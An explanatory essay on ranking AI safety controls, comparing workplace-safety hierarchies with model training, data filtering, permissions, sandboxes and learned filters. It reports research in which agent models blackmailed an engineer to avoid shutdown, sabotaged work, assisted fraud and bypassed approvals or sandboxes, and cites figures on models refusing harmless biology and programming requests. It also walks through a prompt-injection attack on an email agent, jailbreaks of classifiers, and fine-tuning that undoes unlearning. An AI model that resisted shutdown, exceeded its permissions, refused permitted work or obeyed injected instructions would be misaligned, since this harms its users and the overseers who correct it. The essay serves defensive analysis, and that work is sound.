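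Warnings and instructions share third place. The guide also includes training and supervision as ways to reduce risk, but not among its three design steps. According to the guide, employers can often reduce risk further through training and mandatory procedures, while households may not have that option. The truck data, in which a warning alone did about as well as automatic braking, fit this pattern if supervision explains the result. An AI operator may therefore benefit more from a low-ranked control than the developer of a public chatbot can.

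How the guide applies to AI depends on what counts as the product. If the product is the model alone, inherently safe design means changing its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and the restricted account is only a guard. If the product also includes the account and the shared drive, removing the right to delete counts as inherently safe design because it changes how the product operates. The guide's phrase "product or system" allows both readings. Its definition of harm is less flexible and covers only harm to people's health, property and the environment. A deleted file might count as damaged property, but an unfair hiring decision would not fit easily.

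### Inside the model or around it

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adapt the ISO/IEC order to the most capable general-purpose models. They sort controls into four levels and present them in order of expected effectiveness:

1. Data: developers filter hazardous material out of what the model learns from.
2. Model: developers change the model after it has learned, by training it further on examples or feedback, or by trying to remove particular knowledge ("unlearning").
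3. System: monitors, filters and other guardrails surround the model while it runs.
4. Ecosystem: developers give other organisations documentation, incident reports and tools.

The account that cannot delete files would presumably belong at the third level, below training the agent not to delete things.

However, Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the first two levels have the durability that makes safe design rank highly. Early evidence suggests that filtering data can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They conclude that it is hard to predict which data measures will work. Unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but determined users can bring them back with prompts or further training. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem whether anyone can rely on such changes for lasting protection. Their ranking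 is best read as an attempt to apply an existing scheme to AI that also lists where AI doesn't fit.

John McDermid's group at the University of York arrived at nearly the opposite order. Of its five options, a conventionally engineered control outside the model ranks first, and a change inside the model ranks fourth. *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, explains that verifiable engineered controls should come first, with weaker mechanisms such as human monitoring added if the engineered controls are not enough. The centre also wants the protective layers themselves not to rely on the most advanced AI. In its example, a language model steers a drone, and a separate control that engineers can certify by conventional means keeps the drone out of no-fly zones.

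York ranks controls by whether people can assure them, meaning show with evidence that they work. An engineer can list the boundaries of a no-fly zone and test whether the control turns the drone back at each one. Nobody can read a model's weights and confirm in the same way that it will never choose a route through the zone. The most deeply built-in measure is among the easiest to check in a toy, but it may be one of the hardest to check in a language model. ISO/IEC's stated reason for its order therefore supports ranking controls inside the model higher, while York's reason supports ranking controls outside it higher.

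The two approaches also suit different organisations. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a known context such as a self-driving car's road layout, speed limits and weather, with the "upstream" safety of general models. Upstream work covers, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, wherever someone uses it. A developer selling one model to thousands of companies doesn't know which files each of them needs to protect. The company with the shared drive does know and can set account permissions accordingly, but it can do this only for hazards it can specify in advance. An operator can define a no-fly zone by its coordinates but can't define bad advice that way, so York's first option helps less with bad advice.

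York's ranking also puts human checks above changes to the model, though York itself questions that order. The road evidence gives some support to that doubt, because warnings to ordinary drivers prevented fewer striking crashes than automatic braking did. An employee who approves two hundred deletions in an afternoon has a similar attention problem. However, an operator can test its own reviewers, for instance by planting ten bad plans among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It usually has less access to the model, and cannot change it at all if the developer keeps the weights. By York's standard, the order of these two options should depend on which the operator has tested and how well each did.

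### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written a similar ranking into law for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that tidies a shared drive would probably fall outside it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires measures of three kinds from a provider, usually the company that developed the system:

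- elimination or reduction of risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible";
- where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate;
- information for deployers (the Act's word for operators) and, where appropriate, training.

ISO/IEC's guide calls its list an "order of priority", but Article 9 does not describe its own list that way. It requires the provider to ensure all three items, so a provider with a good design must still supply instructions. The order in Article 9 comes mostly from the second item, which covers only the risks that remain after the first. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. Article 4 separately covers AI literacy.

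Article 9 refers to the design and development of the system and does not rank changes to the model above or below changes to its surroundings. A provider could reduce a risk by training the model differently or by limiting what the system can reach, and either would seem to fall under the first item. The article also requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which is close to York's concern with assurance. It also covers risks to fundamental rights, which ISO/IEC's definition of harm leaves out.

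None of this binds a provider yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*, and the National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

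The table compares where the four rankings would put the company's two options. None of the rankings covers this example, so the placements are inferences from their wording.

| Ranking | Order | Account that cannot delete files | Model trained not to delete needed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Safe design; guards; information | First or second, depending on what counts as the product | First |
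| Ziosi and colleagues | Data; model; system; ecosystem | Third of four | Second of four |
| York | Engineered controls outside the model first; changes inside it fourth | First of five | Fourth of five |
| Article 9 | Design and development; mitigation and control; information and training | First, if the provider builds it in | First |

### Is training a model more like design or driver education?

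The last column depends on treating trained behaviour as a form of design. But developers train a model by showing it examples, correcting its answers and, increasingly, explaining what it should do and why. These methods seem similar to driver education, which comes last in the road ranking. If the comparison holds, the rankings that put training near the top are wrong.

Trained behaviour counts as a structural limit, and can be called design, because it protects users without requiring them to do anything. In Haddon's terms, the protection is passive. A driving course reaches one person at a time, and each graduate can ignore it, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy carries the result to every user, including those who never read a warning. The developer can also run thousands of tests before release, while nobody can put a newly licensed driver through a thousand staged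 emergencies.

Training has also produced large measured effects, which driver education has not. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to correct misbehavior in the company's Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

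The researchers then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice but had no opportunity to misbehave itself. These matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave and why), mixed with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through a later round of training. These gains are larger than driver education usually achieves.

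Anthropic later used these methods, along with other changes, in training its released models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Opus 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover only some of the situations in which a model could do harm.

Safety training can be compared to driver education because good behaviour in lessons may not carry over to the road. Kutasov and colleagues traced the original fault largely to this problem. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations, which did not prepare the models to work as agents. Training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus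 4.5, which had received the broader training.

This weakens the argument from testing. A thousand staged emergencies show little if the developer has trained the model on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. A provider could in principle meet an Article 9 threshold the same way, by training the system on cases that resemble its own test, without making it much safer in use.

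A model can also learn about a character without fully adopting it. After the researchers taught models the constitution, the models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that training had not ruled out such failures, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

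Nor can an inspector always tell what a model has learned from its alignment training data, which is meant to make it behave as its developer intends. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. An inspector can see whether a road has a guardrail, but couldn't tell these two models apart by examining only the later training data.

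The comparison with driver education is difficult because a driver has to both notice the danger and control the car, whereas with an AI agent the user supervises and the model acts. So an operator has to ask whether each control depends on the user's attention and whether it depends on the model responding correctly. Trained behaviour doesn't depend on the user, but it depends entirely on the model. The restricted account depends on neither, as long as the permissions are set correctly and the agent cannot get round them.

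The closest road equivalent to trained behaviour is probably automatic emergency braking. It is built in and needs nothing from the driver, but it works less well on curves than on straight roads. It still belongs above driver education, but it doesn't replace a barrier at a cliff edge. Ederer and colleagues' pyramid puts automatic braking above warnings but below changes to the street. Trained behaviour could take the same position, below limits on what the system can access and above messages to users. That agrees with York about the restricted account, but the reasons differ. The pyramid ranks streets above vehicles because streets protect more people, while York's reason is assurance.

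However, users can sometimes persuade a model to act against its training, which passengers cannot do with a car's braking system. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Training is therefore a weaker control against attacks than against accidents, because attackers look for gaps in it. The company whose employees want their files tidied can rely more on trained behaviour than a company that opens its agent to strangers.

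Even a low failure rate matters if an agent is often in situations in which it might misbehave. In one of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, the model misbehaved 3 percent of the time. At that rate, if each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 such situations is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Ordinary office work should present far fewer of these situations than a test designed to provoke misbehaviour. But where one failure would be irreversible, as when an agent deletes the only copy of something, the operator has a strong reason to add a limit that doesn't depend on the model.

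Some changes inside a model are closer to elimination than to education. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, separates measures that keep a model from having dangerous knowledge from measures that shape what it does with the knowledge it has. A model that never learned how to make a chemical weapon doesn't need to refuse to explain it. Yet someone can put the knowledge back by training the model further or by supplying the information while using it. Removing knowledge also offers little to the company with the shared drive, because deleting a file takes one common command that a useful agent will almost certainly know.

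### Five borderline controls

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 frameworks into four classes without ranking them. It puts content filters and model alignment in the technical class, and checks on who may use a system under operational processes. These classes help an organisation divide up the work, but they don't separate controls that need the user's cooperation from those that don't. The table below makes that distinction for five controls that are easy to misplace.

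| Control | Depends on the user's attention or compliance? | Depends on a model responding correctly? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Yes | Structural limit, but a soft one |
| Learned filter | No | Yes, the filter itself | Structural limit with an error rate |
| Approval prompt | Yes | Only if the agent decides when to ask | Runtime warning |
| Age check | Only if users state their own age | Only if a model estimates age | Structural limit if it verifies age; otherwise closer to a conduct rule |
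| Usage policy | Yes | No | Conduct rule |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message, such as "never delete a file without a backup". Unlike a workplace conduct rule, which addresses people, it addresses the model, and the user need not know that it exists. It is therefore a structural limit, but it works only if the model follows it. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and an instruction to stop at nothing increased misbehaviour. An operator can therefore improve or worsen an agent's behaviour with a few sentences. Other text the model reads, such as a document it opens during the task, might also weaken the system prompt's effect.

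A learned filter is a trained model that judges inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Ziosi and colleagues put such filters at the system level. Like a guard, a filter stops a request whatever the user thinks. It would not fit York's first place because, although it stands outside the main model, it is itself a product of training, and no engineer can list every input on which it will fail. Its value depends on its error rate, which developers can at least estimate by testing. If the filter only displays a caution that the user can dismiss, the operator should count it as a warning.

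The approval prompt is a message asking an employee to confirm each deletion. It has a structural part, because the software holds the deletion until someone answers, so the files are safe while the employee is at lunch. Once the employee is back, protection depends on whether they read the message before clicking "yes", so the control as a whole is a runtime warning. If the software sends a prompt for every deletion, the agent cannot skip it, but if the agent decides which deletions need one, the control also depends on the model's judgment. If the software goes ahead with the deletion when no one answers within a minute, the control loses its structural part.

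The term "age check" covers very different controls. A site that asks visitors to type in a date of birth relies on their honesty, so its check is closer to a rule than to a barrier. A site that examines an identity document and refuses access without one has built a structural limit. A third kind uses a trained model to estimate age from a photograph. Like other learned filters, it will make mistakes, admitting some children and turning away some adults. Saeri and colleagues put policies and verification systems for access in the same subcategory, so an operator could not tell from their label which kind it had bought.

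A usage policy sets out what people may do with a system, for example that staff must not let the agent work on the only copy of a client's records. It is a conduct rule, even when users have to tick a box to accept it. Enforcement can make it more effective, as it did for seat-belt laws, but people still have to comply. An operator can sometimes turn the rule into a structural limit by removing the agent's access to the folder that holds those records. New York City did something similar with speed limits by fitting speed limiters to its vehicles.

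## Structural limits on AI systems

The first premise behind the ranking is that a built-in control lasts and that somebody can check it. Controls built into a road have both properties, but those built into an AI system often have only one. A company can check an agent's permissions in a minute, but an administrator can change them just as fast. Leaving material out of a model's training is harder to reverse, but outsiders can seldom check what the developer left out.

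How long a limit lasts also depends on who holds the model's weights. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can add filters that customers cannot remove. Other developers publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model without the filters or fine-tune it (train it further on material of their choice).

| Limit | What it blocks | Who can remove it | How to measure its strength |
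|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model or capability | Use by people without access | The developer, or a thief who copies the weights | Tests of what the model can do; records of incidents |
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a subject | Anyone who can fine-tune the model or hand it the missing facts | Amount of fine-tuning that restores the knowledge |
| Permissions and sandboxes | Particular actions | The operator's administrators, or an agent that finds a way round | Attempts at each forbidden action |
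| Learned filters | Requests or answers that resemble harmful ones | The developer or operator, or an attacker who finds a gap | Share of attacks missed and of harmless requests blocked |

### Withholding a model or a capability

Developers usually rely on tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that such tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. Road inspectors don't have this problem because a guardrail performs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

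Developers can also release a model while withholding some of its abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as identical, except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same arrangement for the next versions, with the less restricted one open only to vetted users. The public model still contains the withheld abilities, so the restriction is only as strong as the filter. Access to Mythos depends on checking who the user is, which can fail in a different way, for instance if a vetted user shares an account.

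Keeping a model entirely inside the company looks like the strongest form of withholding. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at both companies about doing this with future frontier models. The sources say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that internal tests have shown the models to be difficult or even impossible to contain.

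Keeping a model internal leaves the hazard in place, so it is not elimination in the workplace-safety sense. Staff still use the model, and it may be able to run code or reach other computers. An unreleased model can also harm outsiders. Mills reports that such models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

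Whether withholding a model comes close to elimination depends on the hazard. Keeping the model internal removes nearly all of the danger that a stranger will ask it for help with a weapon, provided nobody steals the weights. It removes much less of the danger that the model will act against its instructions, because the company's own staff may be giving it long tasks and wide access. For that second hazard, it is closer to Haddon's strategy of separating energy from people, and its effectiveness depends on the company's internal barriers.

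Anthropic's reply to Axios supports this reading. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which leaves open what happens to a model before release. Some of the insiders Mills spoke to want companies to stop training new models entirely. That would be full elimination, at least for the models never built.

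### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A developer that wants a useful model without one dangerous ability can leave documents on that subject out of its training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. They trained each model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the training data for one model unfiltered and removed text related to biological threats for the others. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version, used only in the final phase, sent such documents to a small classifier that kept the ones it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power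 as training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the harder version of the test, where a model could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The main alternative to filtering is unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. It did about as well as filtering until the models were trained further. When the researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that filtering had removed, the filtered models resisted far better than the unlearned ones. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer had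 been enough to undo earlier safeguards of this kind.

Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology also undid circuit breaking quickly, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge excluded from their training data. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could remove an unlearning safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

Filtering also has a gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The gap may matter less in practice, since a person who can find the right passage needs the model less. A developer could also use the models' ability to answer from supplied text by keeping sensitive facts in a database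 that only trusted users' sessions can reach.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Ziosi and colleagues say that filtering training data works less well for tendencies such as toxic language than for complex knowledge. Work by O'Brien and colleagues supports this. They examined models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and otherwise harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. Earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to attack.

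O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation as a hypothesis. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never saw those documents cannot reconstruct it. But a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words without special knowledge, and it may need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them. If the hypothesis is right, a developer should filter the procedure out of the training data and train the model not to be abusive.

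In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from training data instead of whole documents, which spares the harmless parts of a mixed text. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They measured each filter's strength by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, token filtering cut this figure about 7,000-fold, and document filtering cut it about 30-fold. Both methods worked better in larger models. Knowledge of biology suffered slightly.

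One objection to filtering training data is that a model can't refuse dangerous questions properly if it doesn't understand the subject. Rathi and Radford found this to be true of document filtering. When they trained document-filtered models to refuse medical questions, the models refused ordinary questions nearly as often. After the same training, models with individual medical tokens removed from their data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The token-filtered models had apparently learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. They were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them refuse questions on infectious disease while answering questions on neurology.

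Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

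| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Removing single tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and training against the subject | 2.09 million |

The last method was about 20 times as hard to undo as document filtering, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model, and someone with the weights and a collection of medical papers could easily supply that many.

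The two teams measured different things, which may help explain why these numbers are so far from O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict the text of medical papers, which partly means picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts, which a model can take much longer to learn than the style. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also larger and had trained on far more text. A claim that a filter "withstands" a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

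O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that training on even 300 million tokens takes little computing, but they expect suitable text to be scarce. The fairly harmless research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a truly dangerous one might require scarce expertise. On this view, filtering makes an ability harder to restore, and how much harder depends on how easy the missing material is to find. Medical text is easy to find, so restoring medical ability would take very little effort.

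Outsiders also have trouble checking that filtering happened. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but did not specify what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific, listing the removal of duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaving filters for particular harms to future training. A customer who knew only that the developer had "filtered harmful content" might well have assumed that this covered material about weapons.

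### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it knows. The operator gives it an account, and the computer's ordinary access controls determine which files that account can open or change and which services it can call. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent can work without touching anything outside. It often contains copies of files and has little or no network access.

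Operators can check these limits more directly than any other kind. The company with the shared drive can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a file. If the system blocks the deletion, the limit works, and it will keep working unless somebody changes the settings. But the test covers only what the company thought to try. An account that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank one, which also destroys the contents.

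The operator's own staff are the people most likely to remove a permission limit. An agent with narrow permissions fails at some legitimate tasks, and the quickest fix is to grant it more access. Workers remove machine guards that slow them down for the same reason. Unlike a missing guard, though, the added access isn't visible to a passer-by, so the operator has to compare the agent's current permissions with the intended ones from time to time.

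Agents can also look for gaps in their limits and sometimes get through, whereas a car doesn't look for gaps in a cliff-edge barrier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers that vet its actions in automatic mode. When the company set it an otherwise impossible task, it was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach resources outside its test environment. That is an improvement in how often the model tries, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox would hold if it did.

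### An email agent, before and after separation

Splitting permissions between agents can help even when one of them goes wrong. Suppose a firm lets an agent handle its customer email, with full permission to read the inbox, look up invoices in a company folder and send replies.

1. A stranger sends an email that asks for every customer's invoices to go to an outside address, worded as though the firm's owner had written it.
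2. The agent receives this text together with its real instructions. A language model has no built-in way to tell the two apart, so it may treat the stranger's words as an order. Security specialists call this prompt injection.
3. If it does, it opens the folder and collects the invoices.
4. It sends them. Nothing in the system stopped it except the model's own judgement.

*Beyond guardrails* (2026), by the business software company Red Hat, describes research that trains models to prioritize some sources of text over others. The models handled conflicts between sources correctly about 95 percent of the time in the best test and about 72 percent in the worst. At 95 percent, a model would have about a 64 percent chance of obeying at least one of 20 hostile emails (1 − 0.95²⁰), if each attempt is independent.

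The article also gives a rule of thumb from the software engineer Tim Kellogg that no agent should have more than two of three risky abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things or sending data out. The firm's agent has all three, so the firm divides the work.

1. A reading agent opens the email. It cannot see the invoice folder or send anything. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields: the type of request, chosen from a short list, and an invoice number, in digits.
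2. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects anything that does not fit.
3. An acting agent receives the form but never the email. It looks up the invoice and prepares a reply.
4. Ordinary code lets the reply go only to the address already on file for that invoice.

The same hostile email may still fool the reading agent, but the form has no field for "every invoice" or for a new address. The worst the email can do is cause a false request, such as one for invoice 4471. The customer who owns that invoice then gets an unexpected copy, and the stranger receives nothing. This is a nuisance, and thousands of such emails would be a serious one.

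The protection would disappear if the firm added a box for free-text comments, because the stranger's instructions could then reach the acting agent. But without the box, the form cannot pass on a customer's message that the address on file is out of date. Red Hat notes that agents sometimes do worse at their tasks under this design because it removes context, and that engineers must build it separately for each application. An operator that processes invoices may accept the loss of context more readily than one whose agent answers complaints, because most of a complaint's meaning is in the free text.

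### Ordinary code and trained judgement

The reading agent in this example relies on a trained model's judgement, while the form check and the address rule are ordinary code. An engineer can test code case by case, as with York's no-fly zone, but can't write a complete rule for deciding whether an email is threatening or a chemistry question is sinister. Permissions and most sandboxes rely on code, while learned filters and a model's own refusals rely on trained judgement.

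*Parallax* (2026) measured how often a system that checks an agent's actions before they happen blocks legitimate ones. The test used 50 legitimate, everyday programming actions. With a trained classifier checking every type of action, the system blocked 18 (36 percent). The classifier blocked 14 of these, and a separate evaluator that considers each action in context blocked the other four. The simpler rule-based checks blocked none.

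Developers had trained the classifier to spot hostile instructions in text, and it misclassified ordinary actions such as writing a file, deleting a file or sending an email. It did so with full confidence, so raising the threshold would not have helped. The default configuration sends action types that the classifier tends to misjudge to the evaluator instead. With this configuration, the system blocked none of the 50 harmless actions, but the sample is small and the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 6 percent. An operator also needs to know how often the system blocks harmful actions, since a system that never blocked anything would have no false blocks either.

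A firm can write a rule for where invoices may go and expect almost no errors. But for hazards that no rule can describe, it has to use a trained model and accept that the model will miss some of them and flag some harmless actions.

### Learned filters on inputs and outputs

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of the learned filters that protect its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, checks every exchange and adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. This design cut computation about 40-fold compared with running one large classifier on every exchange.

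For a month starting in December 2025, the team ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. An earlier version, which Anthropic described in 2025, refused 0.38 percent. Some of the queries the newer filter would have refused may have been harmful, so its rate of false blocks would have been at most 0.05 percent.

To measure what the filter missed, the team paid people to attack it. These testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning a way to get detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions. Testers of an older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield three or four on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new filter is probably better, but one weakness is too few to estimate by how much.

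Attackers have bypassed published filters, including some that had done well in tests. But a filter can still reduce harm in some of these cases, because evading it can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that one way of evading an older filter cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent.

A filter also needs replacing as people learn how to get past it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that one technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls on both models. The models returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure measures performance against one known technique, much as a crash test measures performance in one kind of crash, so it doesn't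 show how well the classifier will block new techniques.

The developer also decides how much harmless use to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the model by weeks or months. When the filter flags a query, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In workplace safety terms, this is substitution. The company retrained the filter in August, and biology-related switches to Opus 5 fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through the filter, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not.

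Anthropic later reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity filters, partly because it had begun to allow searches for software flaws. Such a drop can mean that a filter has become more accurate, that the developer has changed what it allows, or both. Customers had pressed for the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

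Models also refuse requests themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models declined to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxin sequences and 7 percent of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxin sequences and 38 percent of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. A refusal is a failure in this task because it leaves the sequence unscreened.

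The rates for filters and refusals look wildly different, mostly because they are shares of different things.

| What did the blocking | Harmless or mixed material | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filter, early 2026 | All customer queries | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's weapons filter, 2025 | All customer queries | 0.38% |
| Fable 5's biology filter at launch | Biology queries | Almost all |
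| Claude Opus 4.8's refusals | Benign biological sequences | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's refusals | Benign biological sequences | 38% |
| Parallax with its classifier on for everything | Ordinary programming actions | 36% |

A filter that refuses few queries overall can still heavily burden a small group of users. If one query in 200 concerned virology, refusing a tenth of those would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A hospital laboratory choosing a model should therefore test it on the laboratory's own questions.

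When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 biology requests were dangerous, a filter with Opus 4.8's rates would block 76 of them and about 6,600 of the others. A developer might accept that if a single dangerous request getting through could help someone build a weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to stop rude messages. Road guardrails rarely involve this trade-off, because they don't stop cars that stay on the road.

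### When one model guards another

A second safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose an agent obeys one hostile email in 20, and a filter misses one in 20. If the failures are independent, one hostile email in 400 gets past both (0.05 × 0.05). But if the filter is a copy of the agent's model and the same wording misleads both, one in 20 still gets through, so the filter adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when a leak in a shared fluid line disables all the brakes it feeds.

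Red Hat raises this objection to filters in general, asking why someone who can trick a model could not also trick the model filtering it. Red Hat adds that a filter has to be fast, so it is usually a smaller model and may not understand something the larger one does. Using an equally capable model as the filter would solve that problem, but it would cost more, slow every answer and make the filter closer to a twin of the model it checks.

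This worry applies to Anthropic's filter, since the team built its separate classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on how far filters share errors by comparing the scores that different filters gave to the same attempted attacks. Two separate classifiers, both built from Anthropic's models, agreed so much that combining them brought only a modest gain. The probe and the separate classifier agreed less, and that combination missed the fewest attacks.

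This is somewhat surprising, because the probe reads the activity of the model it protects and was trained on the same kind of examples as the classifiers. Using a different kind of evidence seems to have mattered more than being a separate model. However, the comparison was between filters, and it did not measure how often a filter fails on the same inputs as the model it guards. An operator would need to know this before multiplying the two error rates.

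An operator can estimate that figure by running a set of hostile emails through the agent and the filter separately, then counting how many get past both. If each fails on 5 percent of 2,000 emails and the failures are independent, about five emails should get past both. If fifty do, half of the emails the filter misses also fool the agent. The operator could then try a filter from another developer, although models trained on much the same public text may still share weaknesses.

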